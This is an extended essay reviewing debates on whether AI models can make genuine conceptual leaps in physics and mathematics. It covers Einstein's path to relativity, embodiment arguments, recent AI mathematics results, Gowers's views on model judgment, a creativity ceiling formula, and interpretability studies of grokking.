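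Zahavy objects that a program learning by reducing its prediction errors would have had no reason to rebuild physics as Einstein did, because the predictions of Newton's theory were already nearly perfect. Most of the evidence for general relativity came after the theory.

However, Newton's theory also left unexplained why gravitational and inertial mass are equal, and replacing two quantities with one makes a theory shorter. Zahavy anticipates this reply. He says that the simplicity was visible only in hindsight, after years in which Einstein's equations had become more complicated, and that a program seeking compression would have added Vulcan instead. This is a good objection to any program that accepts only immediate improvements, but it is weaker against Schmidhuber's full proposal, in which the learner chooses actions that will bring in new data (*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery,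 Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, 2007). Such a learner could have looked for Vulcan, as astronomers did, and failed to find it.

Zahavy's argument about errors also applies mainly to training. A model working on a task can start without an error in planetary data, because someone can ask it why inertial and gravitational mass are equal, or it can generate the question itself while processing a text.

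A case from medicine gives better support to the premise about induction. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how William Farr mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more of them on low ground. Farr blamed bad air that collected there, but low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. A model trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well without arriving at the idea of a germ in the water, because the records were organized around air. The obstacle here was missing data. John Snow, who suspected the water, collected that data by going from house to house and asking which company supplied it.

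### How much was already on paper

The conflict that prompted general relativity had been published by 1905. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, but in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that a model searching the literature could notice such a conflict, much as it finds a bug in code. He even considers the idea of a field theory of gravity modeled on Maxwell's equations to be essentially deduction.

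The conflict could be resolved in more than one way. Around 1912, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström resolved it with a different theory, in which gravity does not bend light. Einstein needed more than the conflict to guide him to his own theory, and the equivalence principle was part of what he used.

But the principle was not enough by itself. In 1911 Einstein used it to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight, and got half the value that his 1915 theory gives. The other half comes from the curvature of space. Einstein took the mathematics of curvature from Bernhard Riemann, who had introduced it in the 1850s, and from others who had turned it into a method of calculation by 1900. General relativity was therefore partly a new combination of existing ideas, and Zahavy's argument concerns only the part that Einstein could not take from earlier work.

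There is also more than one route to the field equations. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarizes a reply to Zahavy by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached them from special relativity and quantum field theory. Feynman assumed that a particle called the graviton carries gravity and deduced most of the rest, so on this route the field equations follow from other assumptions. This route wasn't available in 1915, however, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. Feynman also knew which equations he was aiming for.

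### Whether the jump needed a body

Premise 5 is the weakest. Einstein had never been in a box accelerating through space, so he had to imagine it from things he knew. The box can be described in a few sentences. Newton's laws already imply that objects in it will seem to fall together. Einstein's bold step was to extend the principle to light and the rest of physics, and he could not have learned from bodily sensation that light bends by less than the width of a proton.

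Zahavy could reply that following a thought experiment is easier than inventing one, and that readers understand the elevator thought experiment because they have bodies. A little evidence suggests that the words alone are not enough for some models. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), 张 reported that a model trained only on text from before 1900 mostly failed when its developer described the elevator to it, but the failure may only show that the model was weak.

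Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of

E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. At high frequencies one unit is more than the available heat can usually supply, so a hot object gives off little of that radiation. Classical physics had no such restriction and implied that the object would radiate infinite energy. Planck reached his assumption by calculation, using Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements. No imagined sensation played any part.

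Balani and Panda present this as a response to the infinite prediction. Historians generally give more weight to new measurements that contradicted an earlier formula. Planck found a formula that fitted those measurements and then looked for a way to derive it. On that account, induction played a larger part than Balani and Panda allow, but their point about the body still holds.

Instead of requiring a body, Balani and Panda argue that a system can produce a truly new axiom only if larger errors make it use more energy. They say a model with fixed weights uses the same energy whether its answer is right or wrong. This may be true of a single answer, but when an agent runs a test that fails, the failure enters its context and can lead to hours of further work. Balani and Panda also have no direct measurement of this extra energy use in Planck, and they have not tested a machine that meets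 their requirement.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, makes a narrower claim, that some abductive steps require no body. He describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 was working from a diagram about gravitational waves. His instruction was to search the web for similar-looking images and examine their sources. The model noticed that maps of gravitational lensing, the distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in between, follow the same drawing convention, with line segments whose two ends look alike. It proposed that the two fields rely on equivalent mathematics. Farmer reports that the operators in both fields multiply a pattern of order ℓ on a sphere by a number proportional to

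(ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2)

This is zero when ℓ is 0 or 1, so both lose the same part of the signal.

The session is modest evidence. A person supplied the search strategy, nobody has independently replicated the match, and Farmer does not claim that the match is new. It also connects existing structures rather than introducing a new axiom. Farmer argues more generally that people may have needed bodies to create science's diagrams and terms, even if a body isn't needed to use them. If Zahavy means only that scientific knowledge originally came from people with bodies, models already inherit that knowledge through their training text.

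In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested whether models can give up an obvious answer, one ingredient of a jump. In the simplest puzzle, a model has to fill in a missing set, and the obvious answer has one element. The researchers then add the conditions that an operation must leave one element in place, move something, and return everything to its original place when repeated. Two elements are too few, because the second has nothing to swap with. The conditions allow at most three, so the answer has exactly three.

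On a group of such puzzles, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the obvious answer 106 times out of 108 without extra conditions. With the conditions, they gave the correct answer 159 times out of 162, so they are not stuck with their first answer. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself what conditions his theory should satisfy. Shi and colleagues have not yet tested whether models can do that.

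### A step toward special relativity as formal rules

If someone could write out a conceptual leap as symbolic steps, a machine without a body could in principle make the same leap. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (Aguilar and Aguirre, 2025) is an attempt to do this for two parts of Einstein's path to special relativity. The 2026 version focuses on his conclusion that time is relative and adds a computer search.

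Hendrik Lorentz had introduced a quantity called local time,

t′ = t − ux/c²

for a place at position x as seen from a body moving at speed u, where c is the speed of light. Lorentz considered it a mathematical device with no physical meaning. It helped him explain stellar aberration, the small shift in a star's apparent position that results from the Earth's motion.

Suppose starlight travels straight along the y direction. Its wave has the form f(ωt − ky), where ω is its frequency and k = ω/c. Replacing t with t′ gives

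f(ωt − k(u/c)x − ky)

The new term in x means the light arrives at an angle of about u/c. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometers per second, so u/c is about 1/10,000, or 20 arcseconds, which is the shift astronomers observe.

Aguilar and Aguirre label these expressions. Local time is first labeled "artificial", and one rule passes this label to anything derived from it, including the tilted wave. But astronomers observe the tilted wave, so it is also labeled "empirical". A second rule combines the labels when two expressions are equal. A third passes the combined label back to local time, so local time must be at least partly real. Since local time depends on motion, time itself could be relative.

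The third rule does not always hold. Ptolemy's circles on circles predicted the positions of planets quite well, and by the same reasoning they would be partly real. The rules can suggest that a mathematical device might be real, but someone still has to judge whether it is.

The reconstruction also depends heavily on hindsight. Aguilar and Aguirre chose the labels and rules to fit a path that Norton thinks Einstein could have taken, and their programs searched for a known eight-step sequence. Even so, some search methods rarely succeeded without built-in guidance about which steps to try, though a method that combined probabilities with a neural network did much better. The work shows that at least one version of a famous conceptual step can be written without reference to bodily experience, but not that a machine in 1905 would have chosen those labels or stopped at the right point.

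### Simulators, robots and laboratories

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. He distinguishes these from video generators such as Google's Veo, which in his view shows apples falling because apples usually fall in its training videos. Google DeepMind's Genie generates video that responds to actions. An agent using a more accurate successor to Genie could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens.

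But a simulator can only show the physics it contains. One based on Newton's laws would show objects in the accelerating box falling together, which a model can already work out. It wouldn't show gravity bending light as Einstein's theory requires, and a simulator couldn't learn this effect from ordinary videos because it isn't visible in them. More simulated experience doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a network can predict simulated orbits well without learning the law of gravity. Simulations can help a model think of a hypothesis and work out its consequences, but testing whether the hypothesis is true of the real world takes real observations.

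Premise 6 is also increasingly out of date. Current models can process images and can write and run their own simulations, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can control robots in some tasks. Djajadikerta describes self-driving laboratories, in which AI systems direct instruments that handle real materials. He thinks a robot arm moving liquids is vastly different from human experience, and most of these laboratories work in only one field. But Snow needed a particular fact about each house, and collecting facts of that kind doesn't require a human body.

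The sociologist Harry Collins makes a related argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. In the 1980s, people said that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws. Collins points out that it worked from data that already fitted the laws, so people had already decided what was data and what was noise. He thinks such decisions require engagement with the world, and that science also needs a community that can invent new language for unforeseen problems. Cameras and laboratory robots might meet the first requirement, but having a body doesn't settle whether models and scientists can develop and adopt new terms together, which the second requires.

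### Mathematics

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He suggests that mathematics still requires the jump, but that the simulation would have to explore "the abstract landscape of formal systems". A model with a computer can already do much of this by calculating examples, changing an axiom to see what follows, and checking its proofs in Lean.

Gangloff thinks Zahavy's question about where new rules come from is also the right one for mathematics, but treats Zahavy's scheme as only a starting point. In Gangloff's view, none of the scheme's three kinds of reasoning (deduction, induction and abduction) explains on its own where new mathematical content comes from.

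The history of geometry also poses a problem for premise 5. Mathematicians developed non-Euclidean geometry by denying a postulate that agrees with everyday experience, and Riemann extended the idea of curvature to spaces with any number of dimensions. Nobody can picture or feel a curved four-dimensional space, but Einstein needed the mathematics of such spaces to turn his thought experiment into a theory.

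## The argument that models search only among known kinds of object

Gangloff describes four ways mathematicians have found new concepts: formalizing an existing practice, importing a structure from science, solving a stubborn problem, and connecting distant fields. Gangloff thinks that in each case models do well when someone has already decided what kind of object to look for, and stall when they would have to invent the kind themselves.

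| Source of new mathematics | Historical case | What Gangloff thinks is within reach | Where models stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizing a practice | Turing's account of a clerk calculating by rule | Scoring formalizations that someone has proposed | Picking the practice to formalize |
| Importing structure from science | Entropy | Possibly all of it, but only with accurate simulations to experiment on | Noticing which physical quantity is worth importing |
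| Solving a problem | Galois's groups | Finding a counterexample or a construction | Finding a theory that reorganizes the subject |
| Bridging two fields | The link between a knot's geometry and its signature | Relating quantities that people can already calculate on both sides | Inventing a way to compare the two sides |

Gangloff is most hopeful about the route through science. A system that could rerun a simulated process many times with different settings might detect a quantity that never changes, or one that only increases, as entropy does. Gangloff thinks that systems that work by recombining what they have learned cannot take the other three routes, however much time they are given.

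### Choosing what to formalize

Alan Turing's 1936 paper is the main example. Logicians wanted a procedure that would decide, for any statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Anyone who found such a procedure could have just presented it, but to prove that none exists, Turing first needed an exact definition of "procedure".

Turing found it by thinking about a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper from a rulebook. The clerk can see only a few symbols at a time and has only a limited number of states of mind. At each step, the symbol in view and the current state determine which symbol the clerk writes, which neighboring square the clerk moves to, and whether the state changes. Turing put these steps in a table of rules, which people now call a Turing machine. He then proved that no such machine can decide every statement.

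Gangloff calls Turing's first step *object selection*. Before Turing could compare definitions, he had to see a clerk's routine as something mathematics could define. George Boole had done the same with reasoning, and Kurt Gödel with proof.

Gangloff thinks that models have the necessary information. Their training text describes more mathematicians at work than anyone could meet, and Turing didn't need to look inside a mind, since anybody can watch a clerk. But nothing in ordinary training or use makes one practice stand out as worth formalizing unless a person points to it. A program could try many formalizations and keep those that yield the most theorems, but somebody would first have to tell it what to formalize.

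The history supports this argument less than it seems to, because the problem Turing was working on probably led him to the clerk. His question was about procedures, and he had met it in lectures by Max Newman, who spoke of a mechanical process. Alonzo Church answered the same question slightly earlier with a different definition, and Emil Post independently described almost the same machine in the same year. Three people formalized the same practice within months, so the problem itself probably made the practice conspicuous. A model can also be given a problem. It may not then think of the clerk, but this route may be less distinct from problem-solving than Gangloff's table of routes implies.

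### Programs that search for one kind of object

Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, fit Gangloff's description exactly. FunSearch's record cap set of 512 points shows how.

A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line, where lines can wrap around the edge of the grid. Three different points are on a line exactly when their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would put three points on a line, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

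The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It gives every point in the grid a priority, goes through the points from the highest priority down, and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. They left out only the rule that sets the priorities, and the language model's job was to write that rule:

1. FunSearch shows the model a few earlier rules that did well.
2. The model writes a new rule.
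3. An evaluator runs the program with this rule and counts the points in the resulting cap set.
4. FunSearch stores the rule with its score, or throws it away if the program fails.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of rules and occasionally replaces the weakest populations with descendants of the strongest, which helps keep the search from narrowing to one idea too early. In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points.

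AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop with stronger models and can rewrite whole programs instead of one short function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. It also found a way to arrange 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

In both systems the evaluator fixes the kind of object. Even a brilliant new theory of cap sets would score nothing, because it wouldn't run as a program. Collins similarly argues that computers can make scientific discoveries no person could, as long as they work in a closed space with clean data or fixed rules. But in these two systems the evaluator closes the space. The same language model can write down any definition when asked an open question.

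### OpenAI's ten results

Most of the evidence that models are mainly good at finding particular objects comes from the summer of 2026. On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had obtained new results on ten problems, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. The company released a 249-page collection of manuscripts and Lean proofs of all ten, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

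The most famous result was a group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes, and whether every group is sofic had been an open question since 1999. Another result disproved Alain Connes's conjecture that, for a certain class of groups, an algebra built from a group determines the group.

A third concerned coloring the lines that join every pair of points in a set. Each line gets one of k colors, and the aim is to include as many points as possible without any triangle having all its sides in one color. A simple method handles 2^k points by labeling each point with a different string of k binary digits and coloring each line according to the first digit in which its endpoints differ. Three points can't all differ from one another in the same binary digit, so no triangle has a single color. A better method starts with five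 points and two colors. The ten connecting lines split into a pentagon in one color and a five-pointed star in the other, and neither contains a triangle joining three of the points. Repeating that pattern handles 5^(k/2) points. With ten colors, the two methods give 1,024 and 3,125 points. The model proved that the largest possible number grows faster than C^k for any fixed C.

All three results produce objects, but several others in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* are general theorems. One gives an upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, another gives an upper limit on the size of error-correcting codes, and another gives a minimum size for formulas that compute a quantity called the permanent. The model also found, in every dimension, the largest volume of a convex body whose center of mass is its only interior grid point.

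The theorem on quantum parallel repetition is also general. It concerns a game in which two separated players, who may share entangled particles, answer a referee's questions. If they cannot be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning all of several simultaneous rounds falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The result startled Yuen, among others, who had worked on the problem for a couple of years in graduate school (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026).

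OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem and pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

### Gowers on examples and search

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, responded to the ten results on 12 August. He called them "extraordinarily impressive" and noted that models can prove difficult general statements. But their solutions to the most famous problems were nearly all counterexamples: the non-sofic group, the coloring result, and the solutions to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures.

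The Jacobian conjecture states that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three dimensions in July. Schneier (2026) observes in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that the counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a huge number of possibilities.

Gowers doubted that models have a special gift for statements of the form "there is an object such that ...". Many results have that form without being examples of anything. He compared two theorems, in which ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

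∃N ∀n ≥ N ∃p₁, p₂, p₃: p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = n

∃c > 0 ∀n ∃X, Y: d(X, Y) ≥ cn

Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number n is the sum of three primes. Gluskin proved in 1981 that for every n there are two n-dimensional spaces about as different as such spaces can be. The two results have the same logical form, but mathematicians call Vinogradov's a theorem and Gluskin's an example.

In Gowers's own explanation, models know a great deal of mathematics and work fast, so they can search by making many attempts that a person would think unlikely to succeed. He lists eight ways of looking for an example, and this style suits about half of them, such as trying the standard examples one after another or choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works. Others need more judgment. A mathematician might start proving that an unspecified object has the desired property, and gradually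 work out from the proof what the object must be like. Or she might try to prove that no such object exists and study where the proof fails. At each stage she has to sense whether she is making progress, an ability Gowers calls a "nose".

A rough calculation suggests that good judgment about which steps to try gives people an advantage over a much faster machine only on long proofs. If each step offers 20 choices, and a good mathematician can rule out all but three of them at a glance, she has 3⁵ = 243 paths to consider for a five-step proof, while a machine without her judgment has 20⁵ = 3.2 million. If the machine is a million times faster, it finishes well ahead of her. For a 12-step proof, she has about 531,000 paths and the machine has about 4 × 10¹⁵, so the same machine takes thousands of times longer than she does.

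Gowers based his view that models lack good intuition partly on his own experience. GPT-5.6 Pro's responses often claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one. This seemed promising at first, but after five such claims there had been no progress. He also noticed that experts were often amazed by a model's solution, then decided after looking more closely that a specialist would have found it with a small hint.

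He gave two reasons why judgment might not improve automatically with scale. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models learn from few examples of someone deciding to abandon an approach. And a system that can try everything has less need to be selective. He suggested penalizing models in training for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature.

Gowers thought models would probably acquire the missing judgment quite soon. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticised other coverage for portraying him as a sceptic. Gangloff cites him as independent support, and the two agree that models search widely and judge less well. But Gowers was describing a weakness of the models he used in August and did not claim, as Gangloff does, that the limit is permanent.

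Gowers would accept a proof as a sign of broader ability if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem did. FunSearch looked for large cap sets, and the 2016 proof limited how large they can be. Earlier bounds allowed a cap set to fill a share of the n-dimensional grid that shrinks only slightly faster than 1/n. The new bound showed that the share shrinks exponentially, roughly like 0.92ⁿ. The method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly began to use it elsewhere. He wants a method that is new and surprising, seems natural in hindsight, and would be hard to find by accident.

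### Results that don't fit the pattern

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent, as counterexamples. The rest prove or disprove general statements by argument.

The search behind these results was also narrower than one might expect. OpenAI said that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. That is far more than a person could write about one problem, but far too few to try every path through a long proof, so the model must have been ruling out most bad paths somehow.

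This weakens Gangloff's case, because he concludes that models only recombine partly on the grounds that nearly every headline result had been an object of a known kind. It doesn't refute his conclusion, because a general theorem can be about familiar objects and be proved with familiar methods, and Gangloff already grants that models can deduce things within an existing framework.

Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) illustrates the difference. A favorite trick of Sauer's is to replace a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. By Gangloff's standard they are still recombinations, but so is much of Sauer's own work, since he says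 he has used the trick several times in unexpected places. Gowers likewise said in May that plenty of good human mathematics combines existing knowledge and techniques.

Gowers made that remark in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), a post about a model that had done something less familiar. He had asked it to improve a result by Isaac Rajagopal, then a student, about sets of whole numbers and the sums they produce. Rajagopal had used sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. Their sums coincide only in a few controlled ways, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0 if the set also contains 0. But the numbers grow very quickly, and the twentieth is about 275 billion. The model instead picked numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on with no short additive relations among them, and included 4u₁, 4u₂, 4u₃ and so on as well. This keeps about half of the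 useful coincidences, and the numbers grow far more slowly.

Rajagopal wrote that he would have been very proud to have the idea after a week or two of thought, and the model took less than an hour. He also wrote that, as far as he could tell, the idea was "completely original". The kind of object the model was looking for, a set of whole numbers, was fixed in advance, so searching for a known kind of object can leave a lot of room for originality.

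### From "recombines" to "cannot reach"

Gangloff acknowledges that his premise, that current systems recombine a learned stock of moves, is "a conjecture inferred from an observed pattern". Besides the headline results, he cites a study in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb instead of a general procedure. He calls this indirect evidence at a much smaller scale.

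Even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that any concept is out of reach, because the definition of a group is itself a recombination of old terms. Mathematicians can define nearly everything they study in the language of set theory, whose only basic relation is membership. New rules can also be recombinations of old symbols, like the changed parallel postulate of non-Euclidean geometry.

Gangloff would answer that a model recombines within one type of candidate, such as sets of points, and that the problem determines that type. This is true of FunSearch. But "definitions that can be written in Lean" is also a type, and it includes groups, Turing machines and concepts nobody has thought of. A model that writes freely searches that larger space, though perhaps not well.

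Nor does anything in a model's output rule out a particular text. For each token i in its vocabulary, the network computes a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Since e^z is always greater than zero, every token has some chance of coming next, and so does every finite text. (Many products drop the least likely tokens before drawing one, but the developers can turn that off.)

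A nonzero probability of writing a definition guarantees very little, since random typing could also produce the definition of a group. The size of the probability matters. If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token definition a probability of 0.1, it writes the whole definition about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, which is in practice never. At 0.5 per token, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 0.8, it succeeds about once in 70,000, which is feasible. Anything that makes each correct token moderately more likely, such as a failed proof in the context or further training, can therefore make an impractical search feasible.

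The model also has to recognize a good definition when it writes one. If one in 100,000 proposed definitions is good and the model recognizes half of the good ones, it needs about 200,000 proposals for each success. If it recognizes one in a hundred, it needs about 10 million. So the defensible form of Gangloff's claim is that models are very unlikely to both propose a good new kind of object and recognize that it is good. How often they do both can change from one model to the next.

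His line between known and new kinds is also hard to draw in practice. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has no solution in positive whole numbers when p is greater than 2. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey supposed that there was a solution for some prime p and used it to write down the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

Frey argued that this curve would be too strange to exist. Ken Ribet proved that it would violate a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved enough of that conjecture to settle Fermat's theorem. Gangloff argues that current systems could not take Frey's step because there was no space of candidates to search until Frey built one. But by Gangloff's own test, Frey's curve was a new example of a known kind of object. It is an elliptic curve, and mathematicians had studied elliptic curves for generations. Yves Hellegouarch had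 already connected them with Fermat's equation.

Gowers observes that someone who wants to show that every object with property P also has property Q will often look for a property R that follows from P and implies Q. This is a search for a witness, but the witness is a property, and mathematicians will name it if it is useful. A system that is good at finding witnesses might therefore come up with concepts along the way.

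### A formula for a ceiling on creativity

David Cropley, a creativity researcher at the University of South Australia, argued in 2025 that probability itself limits what a language model can create. He starts from the common view that a creative product must be both effective and novel, and multiplies the two:

C = E × N

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Cropley reasons that a word the model considers probable will fit well but won't be novel, while an improbable word will be novel but won't fit. If p is the word's probability, he therefore sets E = p and N = 1 − p, which gives

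C = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The squared term is never negative, so C is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. Words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09. Cropley places 0.25 near the boundary between everyday and professional creativity and concludes that language models can't rise above the level of a competent amateur.

The algebra is right, but the result depends entirely on setting effectiveness (E) equal to probability (p). Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.01 to a step that completes a proof, and chooses it. Cropley's formula gives the step an effectiveness of 0.01 and a creativity of about 0.01. But the step works, so its effectiveness should be 1 and its creativity 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. Lean accepts a valid proof however improbable its steps were. The ceiling of 0.25 disappears once people measure effectiveness separately from probability, as Schapiro and colleagues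 did when they scored paths through a network of concepts.

Even under Cropley's assumption, the score depends on whether the product is a single word or the whole passage. If each of 100 words has a probability of 0.9, each word scores 0.09. The whole passage has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and its score is also about 0.00003. The formula would limit people in the same way, since a good enough observer could assign probabilities to a novelist's next word.

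The underlying idea is partly right. If a model has learned only to predict human text, its improbable words are often bad, and a setting that makes it choose them more often soon produces nonsense. But this is only true on average. Cropley's formula also defines novelty as being improbable under the model, not as being new in history. After reinforcement learning, a model may give a high probability to a good solution that no person has ever written.

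### Whether more search would be enough

Gangloff argues that more computing power, better search and more training won't enable models to create new concepts, because more search covers a given type of candidate more thoroughly without adding new types. He thinks prompting doesn't help either, because it too combines what is already there.

This answer is good where a fixed evaluator defines the type, but weaker where training changes what the model tends to propose. Experience also supports the reply. Gowers's group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by first understanding how people do it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) acknowledges that language models then proved such theorems without any of the group's insights. He calls this swallowing the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' term for the repeated finding that general methods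 with more computing power overtake methods built on human understanding. So far, though, the lesson concerns proofs, which have a clear test of success that new concepts lack.

Reports that count failures also show that success rates remain low. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open on his website in August. Each model had $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. In the October release, OpenAI's model obtained results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Both figures show that a model's search still usually fails when the kind of answer is known in advance, though neither measures how often a model invents a concept.

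Gangloff describes his position as "a bet that could lose". He would be wrong if a system proposed a new category of object, not just a new member of an old one, and its consequences later showed that the category was worth having. Finding out could take a while, because his criterion is that real concepts turn out to be short and reused. Galois wrote his main paper on equations and groups in 1831, and Joseph Liouville published it only in 1846.

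## Whether training forms new concepts inside a network

Gangloff's argument is about what a model proposes in writing, but training might also give a network a concept that it never puts into words. A model *states* a concept when it writes a term or definition that people can read. It *represents* a concept when a pattern in its internal numbers tracks some property of the input and the network uses that pattern to reach its answer. A model can do either without the other. It might recite the definition of a mathematical group but fail to recognize one in an unfamiliar problem, or a chess program might respond to a kind of weakness that no player has named.

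A concept inside a network would not match what Galois did, because nobody can cite or teach it until someone extracts it. It still bears on the claim that models can never create concepts, because if training can build a concept that nobody supplied, a network is not limited to rearranging the concepts in its data.

### How a small network learned to add on a circle

The best-understood example is a network that learned addition with the numbers 0 to 112, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 is 17 (130 − 113). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input indicated that 3 comes after 2.

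The training method, gradient descent, calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1 percent at each step. A weight that has no effect on the predictions therefore shrinks by about 63 percent in 1,000 steps.

For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the sums in its training data and got unseen sums wrong. Over the next 8,000 steps, a general method formed in the weights, though accuracy on unseen sums hardly changed. Then the memorized answers faded, and accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. A general method needs smaller weights than a memorized table, so weight decay favored it, much as Schmidhuber's account of discovery as compression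 would suggest. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never switched from memorization to the general method.

The method places the numbers around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number n sits at 14n/113 of a full turn if k is 14, at 35n/113 if k is 35, and so on. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, it adds 60 and 70 as follows:

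1. It finds the two angles. Since 14 × 60 = 840, which is 7 × 113 + 49, the number 60 sits at 49/113 of a turn, or 156.1°. In the same way, 70 sits at 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1°.
2. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70.
3. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786

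   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = −0.189 + 0.808 = 0.619

The resulting values are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, which is 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 is at that angle because 14 × 17 = 2 × 113 + 12. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 38.2°. The right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998 because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn of 113. Finally, the network adds the scores from all five circles. The total for 17 is 5, while 25 gets 0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418, or about 1.4.

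The real network gives some circles more weight than others. Nanda and colleagues found that the error rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, and fell when they removed everything else. The network was therefore using the circles to produce its answers.

Nobody had given the network the idea of a circle. In Boden's terms, the idea was new to the network but not to history, and the network could not state it. Nanda and colleagues recognized it because they already knew trigonometry, and even then it took a lot of work by hand. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator, so the method is not limited to one type of network. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other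 training settings can lead to different mechanisms.

### Good predictions without the law

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a network has found the concept a scientist would want. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect even for new systems, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

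They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already worked with forces should need only a few examples to start predicting them. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1 percent of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

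They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so they gave the network two force values from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not even contain the distance. When a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

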